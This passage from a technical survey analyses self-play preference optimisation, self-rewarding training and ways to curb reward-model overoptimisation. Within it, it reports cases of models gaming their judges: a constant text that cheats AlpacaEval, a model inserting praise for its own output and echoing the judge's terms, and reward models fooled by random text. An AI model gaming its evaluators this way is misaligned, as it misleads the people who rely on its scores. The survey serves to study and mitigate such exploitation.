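The best of the nine policies in the longer SPPO run reached 29.2%, more than six points below the result with the combined penalty. Forward KL alone shortened responses as its weight increased, but it also lowered the raw win rate. Tang and colleagues combined it with reverse KL to get the higher win rate without as much extra length. Reverse KL is often thought to reduce variety, but they suggest that it increased variety here because the penalty preserved several good ways of answering that the reference policy already had.

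The gains on other models were uneven. Reverse KL raised the corrected win rate from 38.8% to 43.7% for Llama-3-8B, but only from 50.5% to 51.8% for Gemma-2-2B. For Llama, the combined penalty reached 41.8%, less than reverse KL alone, and forward KL alone scored below SPPO, at 36.6% with the heavier of two weights.

PairRM preferred the Mistral policy with the combined penalty to the third SPPO policy 57% of the time, while ArmoRM, a reward model not used in training, gave the two similar average scores of 0.719 and 0.716. If the penalty worked by limiting exploitation of PairRM, the penalised policy should do relatively worse with PairRM as the judge and better with others. It seems to be better optimised for PairRM rather than to exploit it less. Replacing PairRM with an 8-billion-parameter GPM improved the penalised Llama policy by only 0.44 points, so PairRM's errors may not have been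 limiting its performance.

Response lengths also give reason to doubt that the penalized policies stay closer to their reference. The original Mistral model's responses averaged 1,676 characters, compared with 2,163 for SPPO's third policy and 2,286 for the policy with the combined penalty. For Llama, the averages were 1,899 for the original model, 2,066 for SPPO's third policy and 2,504 with reverse KL. On Mistral, a heavier reverse KL penalty made responses even longer. However, length is only one dimension of a policy, and the paper's tables don't give the KL divergences that would show how far each policy moved from its reference.

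The penalty may also be very small. At a fixed point of training, a weight of λ in this loss is equivalent to a penalty weight β of at most λ/η in the game. If Tang and colleagues kept SPPO's η of 1,000, their reverse KL weight of 0.5 corresponds to β = 0.0005 or less. At that value, a policy 100 nats from the reference is penalised by at most five percentage points of win rate, so the penalised equilibrium would differ little from the original one unless the policies moved very far. Their convergence theorem would not apply either, since it requires a step size no larger than the penalty weight. The gains may still be real, but they would have to come from how the penalty changes the first few updates, which the equilibrium theory doesn't describe.

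Some of the advantage probably comes from tuning. Tang and colleagues chose the type and weight of the penalty separately for each base model, considering the corrected AlpacaEval win rate when they chose the combination for Mistral, while SPPO kept its default settings. The result is sensitive to these choices. Reducing the forward KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the third policy's win rate from 35.4% to 32.2%.

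### AlpacaEval's single judge and single opponent

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark behind most of these numbers. The policy answers 805 fixed instructions, and a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with GPT-4 Turbo's own answer to the same instruction. For each pair, the judge returns the probability that the policy's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

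The raw win rate depends heavily on length. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, it won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, and when they asked for as much detail as possible it won 64.3%. To correct for this, they fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on each model:

P(win) = σ(θ + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + ψ · γ)

Here θ is the model's general quality, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and γ measures how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The coefficients φ and ψ give the effects of length and difficulty. Setting Δ to zero and averaging over the instructions gives the length-corrected win rate. With φ = 0.5, for example, an answer longer by one standard deviation gains 0.38 in log odds, which raises a 51% chance of winning to 60%.

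The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This supports using AlpacaEval to rank models in general, but it is much weaker support for using it to evaluate a policy trained for many rounds against a judge that may share GPT-4 Turbo's preferences. Dubois and colleagues found that the models that dropped most in rank under the correction were open models trained with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that such models had been exploiting the judge's bias.

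*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from a model to separate length from quality. If every answer is much longer than the baseline's, tanh(Δ/s) is always close to 1, and the regression can estimate only the sum θ + φ. A raw win rate of 70% could then mean a corrected rate of 70%, if quality explains all of it, or 50%, if length does. SPPO's ninth policy averaged 3,402 characters per answer, compared with 2,049 for the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, so its corrected win rate is less reliable than those of the early iterations.

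Even a perfect correction for length would leave the judge's other biases in place. If PairRM and GPT-4 Turbo both overrate confident answers with many headings, self-play on PairRM will raise the AlpacaEval win rate without improving the answers. Evaluating against only one opponent can also mislead. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the policy trained with RSPO's combined penalty was 3.3 points ahead of SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of comparisons. When PairRM compared the two policies directly, each won half the time. Both the judge and the opponent differ between these results, so they don't show whether the lead is due to the judge or the opponent.

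Judges of this kind can fail completely. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) answered every instruction with the same unrelated text and got a length-corrected win rate of 86.5%, when the best verified model had 57.5%. They designed that text to deceive the judge, but a policy can find cruder tricks during ordinary training. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how a software environment would respond to an agent's actions, with another model grading the predictions. The model being trained learned to raise its scores without improving its predictions, by inserting praise for its own output, such as a remark that the operation had succeeded with every field filled in correctly, and by repeating key terms from the judge's instructions.

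### Models that judge their own responses

In self-rewarding training, one model is both the policy and the judge. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang et al., 2024) introduced the method with Llama 2 70B. The model writes several responses to a prompt, then grades them following a separate instruction. The grades determine the preferred response in each pair, DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the updated model does both jobs in the next iteration. The method is meant to let the judge improve along with the policy, which a frozen reward model can't do. Yuan and colleagues report that over three iterations the model got better at both following instructions and judging.

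Its raw AlpacaEval win rates, which Wu and colleagues list for comparison, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its average response grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters over the same iterations. Wu and colleagues give no length-corrected rates for these models, and the experiment with concise and detailed answers shows how much length alone can change a raw win rate.

The convergence theorems for self-play don't cover this procedure, because they assume a fixed preference function. Each update here changes the preferences along with the policy, so training has no single game to solve. A model that comes to favour long answers as a writer may also come to favour them as a judge. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, the most consequential open question about such methods is whether training a model on its own verdicts escapes this circularity or only moves it elsewhere. *Process-based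 Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing methods do poorly on mathematics, and instead has the model judge individual steps of a solution.

Self-rewarding can also stall without any drift in the judge. Suppose the judge misjudges 10% of good responses and 10% of bad ones, and training pairs an approved response with a rejected one. If half the policy's responses are good, 81% of the pairs correctly place a good response above a bad one. If 95% are good, only 32% do, even though the judge's error rates are the same. In most of the other pairs, both responses are good and the judge has rejected one by mistake, so the preference is noise.

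A weak starting model causes a different problem. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that a single update to a sufficiently poor model has a substantial chance of producing a model whose most likely outputs are poor, and that repeating the update makes the result depend less on the starting model. The reward in these theorems is the log probability that the model assigns to its own response, so they don't show that repeated updates fix a poor model that instead grades its responses by following an instruction, as in the method of Yuan and colleagues.

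Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, measured how accurate such grades have to be. They define self-reward fidelity as the agreement between the model's grades and an oracle's on responses from the current policy, and they used GPT-5 as the oracle. When grades are either 0 or 1, fidelity is the share of responses on which the two agree. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety questions for three iterations. The model started with a fidelity of 84.8%, and GPT-5 approved 89.9% of its responses.

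The team then corrupted a chosen fraction of the model's correct grades and trained again. The last column gives the change in the share of responses that GPT-5 approved.

| Correct grades corrupted | Initial fidelity | Change after three iterations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.8% | +2.3 points |
| 5% | 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 15% | 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 80% | 17.0% | −78.3 points |

Correcting wrong grades instead raised the final approval rate to as much as 95.6%. The change from improvement to decline happens within a fairly narrow range of fidelity, but that range depends on the model and the task. It was different for Llama-3.2-3B, so 80% is not a general threshold.

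A second experiment separates the harm done by bad grades from the harm done by a judge that changes. In a control run, a frozen copy of the starting model did all the grading, and both runs shared the same first update. Between that update and the third iteration, at an initial fidelity of 72.1%, approval fell another 12.8 points with the self-rewarding judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. At 17.0%, it fell another 48.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. The first update therefore accounts for only about half a point of the self-rewarding run's 13.3-point loss at 72.1%, and nearly all the rest depends on the judge changing with the policy.

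This doesn't make a frozen judge safe in general, since Gao and colleagues froze their proxies and still saw the gold score fall. Three iterations may be too few to show such a fall. The corrupted grades were also chosen at random from the correct ones, whereas a real bias, such as favoring longer responses, produces the same error every time, which the policy can exploit.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues also ran versions in which they did not alter the grades and changed only the order or wording of the training prompts, to expose the model to its own misjudgements. After three iterations, GPT-5's approval of Llama-3.2-3B's responses fell from 88.6% to 39.9% in one version and 32.1% in the other. Fidelity fell along with the quality of the responses. A developer can detect such a fall only by comparing the model's grades with an outside judge's, an expense that self-rewarding training is meant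 to avoid. In this study, the outside judge was another language model.

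## Repairing the preference signal and widening the set of opponents

An outside judge can reveal that a preference signal is wrong, but the developer still has to repair it. Some repairs improve the signal and others change the opponents, and neither kind can replace the other. In the game among D, E and F, always giving E is the equilibrium, but the flawed judge from the same example gives D a 60% chance of beating E when the true figure is 40%. The table shows what a policy learns when it trains against an opponent that always gives F, or against three opponents that always give D, E and F respectively.

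| Judge | Opponents | D's win rate | E's win rate | Best response | Exploitability under people's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | F | 90% | 80% | D | 0.1 |
| Flawed | D, E and F | 67% | 57% | D | 0.1 |
| Correct | F | 90% | 80% | D | 0.1 |
| Correct | D, E and F | 60% | 63% | E | 0 |

The policy reaches E only when the developer both corrects the judge and widens the set of opponents. Adding opponents leaves the judge flawed, and even under the correct judge, the best response to F can still be beaten. With the correct judge, E is the best response only when D and E make up more than half of the opponents' responses, so three opponents that mostly give F would not help.

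### Combining several reward models

Larger proxy reward models and more data reduce overoptimisation, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) points out that scaling up is not always feasible, because these models usually start from extensively pretrained language models. An ensemble instead combines several reward models of the size the developer already has. The developer can average their scores, take the lowest, or subtract a measure of their disagreement from the average.

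Suppose five models all score response B at 1.5, while one scores the bleach response C at 6 and the other four score it at 1. C's average is 2, so averaging selects C. The two more cautious rules, which use the lowest score and the average minus one standard deviation, give C 1 and 0. Both give B 1.5, so they select B. If all five models score C at 4, every rule selects C.

The benefit therefore depends on how independent the models' errors are. If each of k models has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is

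v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

In the earlier example with normal scores and errors, a response with a proxy score of 3 had an average gold score of 1.5. If the proxy score is instead the average of five models with independent errors, the average gold score rises to 2.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models raise it only to 1.9, and no number of models can raise it above 2. Subtracting the disagreement between models does not remove the shared part of the error, because that part is the same in every model.

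*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that training a policy on one reward model did not improve its score under another reward model trained on the same data. Using ensembles of reward models reduced this problem. Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds (the random numbers that start pretraining) generalised better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and both kinds outperformed single models. But pretraining several models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model several times, and even these ensembles did not prevent some exploits, because all their members made similar errors.

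Ensembles need less compute when their members share more weights. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes some ensembles that add several output layers to one network and others that give each member its own LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a shared network. It cites a comparison in which the adapters worked better against exploitation, as one would expect if sharing less makes the members' errors more independent. Another option is to average the members' weights into a single model, which takes no more compute to run than one reward model.

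Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) trained two reward models on the same gold labels with different random seeds. On the starting policy's responses, the correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05, so penalising disagreement there would mostly add noise. On responses from a policy trained to fool one of the models, the correlation was −0.70. That policy searched for responses that the other model scored low, and that search may explain part of the stronger correlation.

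### Pessimism about rare responses

A penalty can also make training cautious without a second reward model, if it charges enough for responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence for this purpose when training uses a fixed dataset. For one prompt it is

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)² / π_ref(y) − 1

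Raising a response's probability from q to p adds about p log(p/q) to the KL divergence but p²/q to the chi-squared divergence.

The chi-squared divergence matters because it limits how far a policy can magnify the reward model's errors. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

average error under π ≤ √(1 + χ²) · √(average squared error under π_ref)

Suppose the reward model overrates C, which has a reference probability of 0.0001, by 5 and scores everything else correctly. Its root-mean-square error under the reference policy is only 0.05. A policy that gives C half the time has a chi-squared divergence of about 2,500 from the reference policy, and its average score is 2.5 too high. That is fifty times the root-mean-square error, which is about the most that this divergence allows.

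The two penalties also produce different policies. Under a KL penalty, a response's probability grows exponentially with its score. Under a chi-squared penalty it grows linearly:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − c) / (2β))

where c makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the developer sets the weight of each penalty so that, of two equally likely responses with a score gap of 1, the better one ends up with a probability of 73%. If C then scores 10 more than every other response, the policy with the KL penalty gives C 69% of the time and the policy with the chi-squared penalty gives it 0.1% of the time.

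A chi-squared penalty can also prevent the failure that heavy-tailed errors cause under a KL penalty, provided the errors have finite variance. In the earlier example, exploiting rarer and larger errors cut the KL divergence from 0.08 to 0.002 nats for the same gain in proxy score, but raised the chi-squared divergence from about 100 to about 10,000.

But the penalty depends only on how rare a response is, not how good. If C were an excellent answer, the policy would still give it only 0.1% of the time. The penalty also does little about errors on common responses, such as a preference for slightly longer answers. In the RSPO experiments, which used fresh samples instead of a fixed dataset, a chi-squared penalty improved on unpenalised SPPO but did worse than reverse KL.

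Zhang, Chen and Jiang's 2026 method for penalised games reaches a faster rate without pessimism, but its guarantee relies on the dataset's coverage. They measure coverage with an amplification factor for each pair of responses. This factor is the largest possible ratio, over any two candidate models, of their squared disagreement on that pair to their average squared disagreement over the dataset.

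Suppose the reference policy wrote both responses in every comparison, giving B 20% of the time and C 0.01% of the time. Only one comparison in 25,000 is then between B and C. If two candidate models can differ on that pair alone, the pair's amplification factor is 25,000. The theorem requires the average factor to be bounded for comparisons between the equilibrium policy and any opponent, including one that always gives C. The theorem therefore removes the need for pessimism only when the dataset covers the comparisons that would reveal the preference model's error.

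### New comparisons from the current policy

The missing comparisons become easy to collect once the policy has changed. In the carpet example, 1,000 pairs from the reference policy contain 0.04 comparisons between B and C on average. After 25 rounds of self-play, when the policy gives B 63% of the time and C 37%, 1,000 pairs contain about 465. People prefer B in 95% of these comparisons, so refitting the preference model on them should correct its error.

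Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this approach over four rounds. In each round, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 instructions. The team then trained a proxy with 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They varied three choices:

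- The proxy's training data came from the latest round only, from all rounds together, or from a sample of all rounds with a constant size.
- The reward came from the latest proxy, from an ensemble of all the proxies so far, or from a single proxy with their averaged weights.
- The policy started each round from the previous policy, from the original supervised model, or from an interpolation between the previous policy and its own starting point.

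Overoptimisation tended to decrease from round to round while gold scores rose, though most methods gained little after the third round. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds. Keeping all the data worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting from the supervised model was robust but limited how far the policy could improve, and policies that started elsewhere often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

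Some of the benefit may come from more data rather than fresher data. The fourth proxy trained on 4,000 comparisons when all rounds were kept, but on only 1,000 when it used just the latest round. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Separating the two explanations would require training a proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy, which none of the three data options does. The proxies also trained for five passes, while Zhu and colleagues saw overfitting begin after one or two. The early proxies may therefore have been unusually easy to exploit.

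Even with enough data, new comparisons correct only the errors that a policy has already found and that labellers recognise, and the next policy can find others.

### Searching for errors in advance

Adversarial training looks for these errors before ordinary training reaches them. Bukharin and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a separate policy that attacks the reward model. Let R₁ be the score from the model under attack and R₂ the score from another reward model. The attacking policy receives

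R₁ − λR₂

whenever R₁ is above the starting policy's average score for the prompt, and a lower reward otherwise. The weight λ is usually greater than 1, which steers the search towards responses that the other model considers bad.

The developer keeps the responses on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. Each becomes the loser in a new comparison against an above-average response from the starting policy, and no person checks the label. The developer adds about 1,000 of these comparisons to the original data and retrains the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

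In an experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the attack succeeded on every test prompt. It counted as a success if it produced a response that the proxy scored above the starting policy's average and the gold model scored almost two standard deviations below that average. A policy trained on the proxy for three times the best number of steps produced such a response on only 1.3% of prompts. Against three leading reward models, one of them with 340 billion parameters, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time. These models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation or with random text in the middle. After adversarial training of the reward model, a policy could train for three times as many steps without visible exploitation.

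Like an ensemble, the method tends to miss errors that its two models share, because the search moves away from them. With λ = 2, gibberish that the models score at 2 and −3 gives the attacker a reward of 8, while a bleach response that both score at 4 gives it −4. If R₂ underrates an unusual but good response, that response can enter the dataset as the rejected one. Even after the attack stops working, other searches may still find errors.

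### Preferences between near-identical responses

SPPO has a more specific problem with its preference signal. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, found that PairRM often strongly prefers one of two responses that mean almost the same thing, and SPPO then trains the policy to match that preference. Their method measures the similarity S of the two responses, from 0 to 1, using a separate model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. It then shrinks the win rate towards one half:

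calibrated P = 1/2 + (1 − S) · (P − 1/2)

With the step size of 1,000 from the original SPPO experiments, a 90% win rate gives a target increase of 400 nats in log probability. If the two responses have a similarity of 0.95, the calibrated win rate is 52% and the target increase is 20 nats. Label smoothing also limits confidence, but by the same amount for every pair. The method adds a second loss term that pushes the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart, because weaker preference targets might otherwise let them merge.

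After three iterations, Mistral's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 30.8%, compared with 28.5% under SPPO, and Llama's was 41.0%, compared with 38.8% under SPPO. The team also tested the two changes separately on Llama, using a different version of the GPT-4 judge. SPPO scored 44.8%, calibration alone 46.2%, the representation term alone 45.2%, and both together 47.5%. A single win rate in this range has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be noise, although using the same prompts for every policy makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

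On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, SPPO's score with Llama fell from 31.0% to 29.8% over three iterations, while the calibrated version rose from 30.0% to 31.5%. This fits the claim that calibration makes training more stable. But the runs ended at the third iteration, where the longer SPPO run by Tang and colleagues peaked, so they do not show whether calibration prevents the decline that followed.

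Calibration can weaken a correct preference when two similar answers differ in an important detail. If two answers about cleaning a carpet are identical except that one recommends detergent and the other chlorine bleach, the preference for the correct one can fall from 90% to 52%. Calibration also does little to reduce a preference for longer answers when they add different content. The calibrated Llama policy's responses averaged 2,287 characters, compared with 2,066 for SPPO.

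The calibrated win rates of two policies still add up to one, so Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that SPPO's convergence guarantee still applies. The policy now converges to the equilibrium of the calibrated game, which may differ from that of the original game. In the three-group cycle, suppose y₁ and y₂ have a similarity of 0.9 and the other pairs have a similarity of zero. The calibrated equilibrium then assigns probabilities of 47.6%, 47.6% and 4.8% to y₁, y₂ and y₃. Under the original preferences, that policy has an exploitability of 0.071, while the uniform policy has an exploitability of zero. Calibration is an improvement here only if the preference between y₁ and y₂ was mostly noise.

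### A population of opponents

All these repairs leave the choice of opponent alone. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against one opponent at a time makes a policy oscillate and explore too narrowly. They define a game among n policies in which policy πᵢ maximises

E[P(yᵢ ≻ all yⱼ with j ≠ i | x)] − β · KL(πᵢ ‖ π_ref)

Each policy contributes one response, and P is the probability that yᵢ wins against the whole group. The update in the theoretical analysis uses a response's average win rate against the n − 1 opponents. This equals its win rate against a single opponent that picks one of those policies at random, so several opponents that behave alike are no better than one.

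In the main practical version, TD-MNPO, the other players are earlier checkpoints of the same training run. They do not write any of the responses that training compares. The current policy writes both responses, a reward model picks the winner, and training minimises a loss that in its squared form is

(log(π(y_w) / π(y_l)) − Σⱼ λⱼ log(πⱼ(y_w) / πⱼ(y_l)) − target)²

The earlier checkpoints πⱼ enter only through their log probabilities, weighted by λⱼ. They act as a combined reference policy, much like π_mix in INPO, which the paper lists as a special case.

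The experiments started from a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters and ran for three iterations, with GPT-5-mini as the judge at evaluation.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| TD-MNPO | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |

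The lead over INPO is clearest on Arena-Hard. Some of it may come from tuning, because Wu, Huang and colleagues searched over the checkpoint weights and the target for their own method, while the baselines followed published code or settings. On AIME 2024, they present TD-MNPO's 3.3% against zero for the baselines as a sign of superior reasoning, but 3.3% is one solved problem out of 30.

The AlpacaEval win rate was 53.3%, 54.3%, 57.3% and 57.4% with one, two, three and four players, respectively. The fourth player added almost nothing, as one would expect if another checkpoint from the same run contributes little new. The same pattern could also arise if the gain comes from a better reference mixture rather than from the opponents.

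The multiplicative-weights run on the three-group cycle shows that checkpoints need to differ substantially for mixing them to help. The first two policies are so similar that an equal mixture of them is about as exploitable as either one alone, and the best response to it is still y₂. The average of all 23 policies is much less exploitable because those policies cover the whole cycle. Three iterations of language model training probably produce policies that are similar to each other, like the first two here, though only direct comparisons between the checkpoints could confirm this.

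TD-MNPO's preferences came from ArmoRM, which scores each response separately, so they contain no cycles. Its results therefore can't show that a population of opponents helps with the cyclic preferences that motivated the method.

A second version, HT-MNPO, trains three policies with a different reward model for each, which makes the policies more likely to differ. Their AlpacaEval win rates were 57.6%, 56.0% and 59.6%, which is 1.8 to 3.9 points higher than with two policies. Because the policies no longer share one preference function, the game is no longer constant-sum and the method has no convergence guarantee. Each policy still trains only on its own responses and its own reward model's ratings, so any error that all three reward models share remains.

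### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

A developer can also keep the same opponent and change how much each comparison counts. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* replaces the average win rate of a response y against an opponent μ with

R[P(y ≻ y″ | x)], with y″ from μ

where R is a risk measure that gives more weight to low probabilities of winning. One such measure, conditional value at risk (CVaR), averages only the worst share α of outcomes. Entropic risk includes every outcome but gives the bad ones exponentially more weight.

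Suppose one response has a 60% chance of beating each of the opponent's possible responses. Another has a 90% chance against three quarters of them and a 10% chance against the rest. The second response has the higher average win rate, 70% to 60%, but the first has the higher CVaR at α = 0.25, 60% to 10%.

Self-play still works because adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to R, which keeps the two players' incentives identical. The paper proves that the game with a KL penalty has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Training converges if the penalty is strong enough to offset the distortion from the risk measure. But the players no longer maximise their average win rate, so the equilibrium does not guarantee winning half of all comparisons.

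The experiments used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. A policy won a comparison only if a language model preferred its response and a separate cost model rated it safer. On randomly chosen prompts, the policy trained with entropic risk at τ = 10 won 82.2% of comparisons with the starting model. Its safety win rates were 1 to 3 percentage points higher than the comparable risk-neutral policy's, and the paper reports no loss in the preference win rate.

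The next table shows the combined win rate on the worst 12.5% of prompts, pooled over eight opponents. The last three columns cover prompts where helpfulness and safety conflict, prompts with the most severe safety violations, and prompts with mild violations.

| Training objective | Random | Conflict | Severe | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 27.1% | 33.8% | 57.2% | 50.8% |
| Entropic risk, τ = 5 | 30.8% | 37.1% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
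| Entropic risk, τ = 10 | 37.1% | 40.3% | 60.9% | 53.6% |
| CVaR, α = 0.25 | 36.8% | 37.2% | 56.5% | 49.4% |
| CVaR, α = 0.125 | 30.8% | 34.2% | 56.8% | 48.6% |

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* says risk-sensitive training has a consistent advantage across all four groups, but in this table only entropic risk at τ = 10 shows that consistent advantage. The other three settings fall below the risk-neutral policy on both severe and mild violations. The evaluation used 100 samples, so the worst 12.5% is only 12 or 13 prompts, and the reported uncertainties range from about 5 to 12 points.

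The table measures results on the hardest prompts, whereas training emphasises the opponent's strongest responses to a given prompt. Focusing training on a smaller share of bad outcomes (α = 0.125 instead of 0.25) gave worse results in three of the four groups.

Risk-sensitive training also relies on the same judge. In the carpet example, the flawed preference model gives response C a win rate 2 points higher than response B's against A, and 10 points higher against both B and C. Both responses have their lowest win rates when the opponent is B or C, so emphasising the worst outcomes increases C's advantage.
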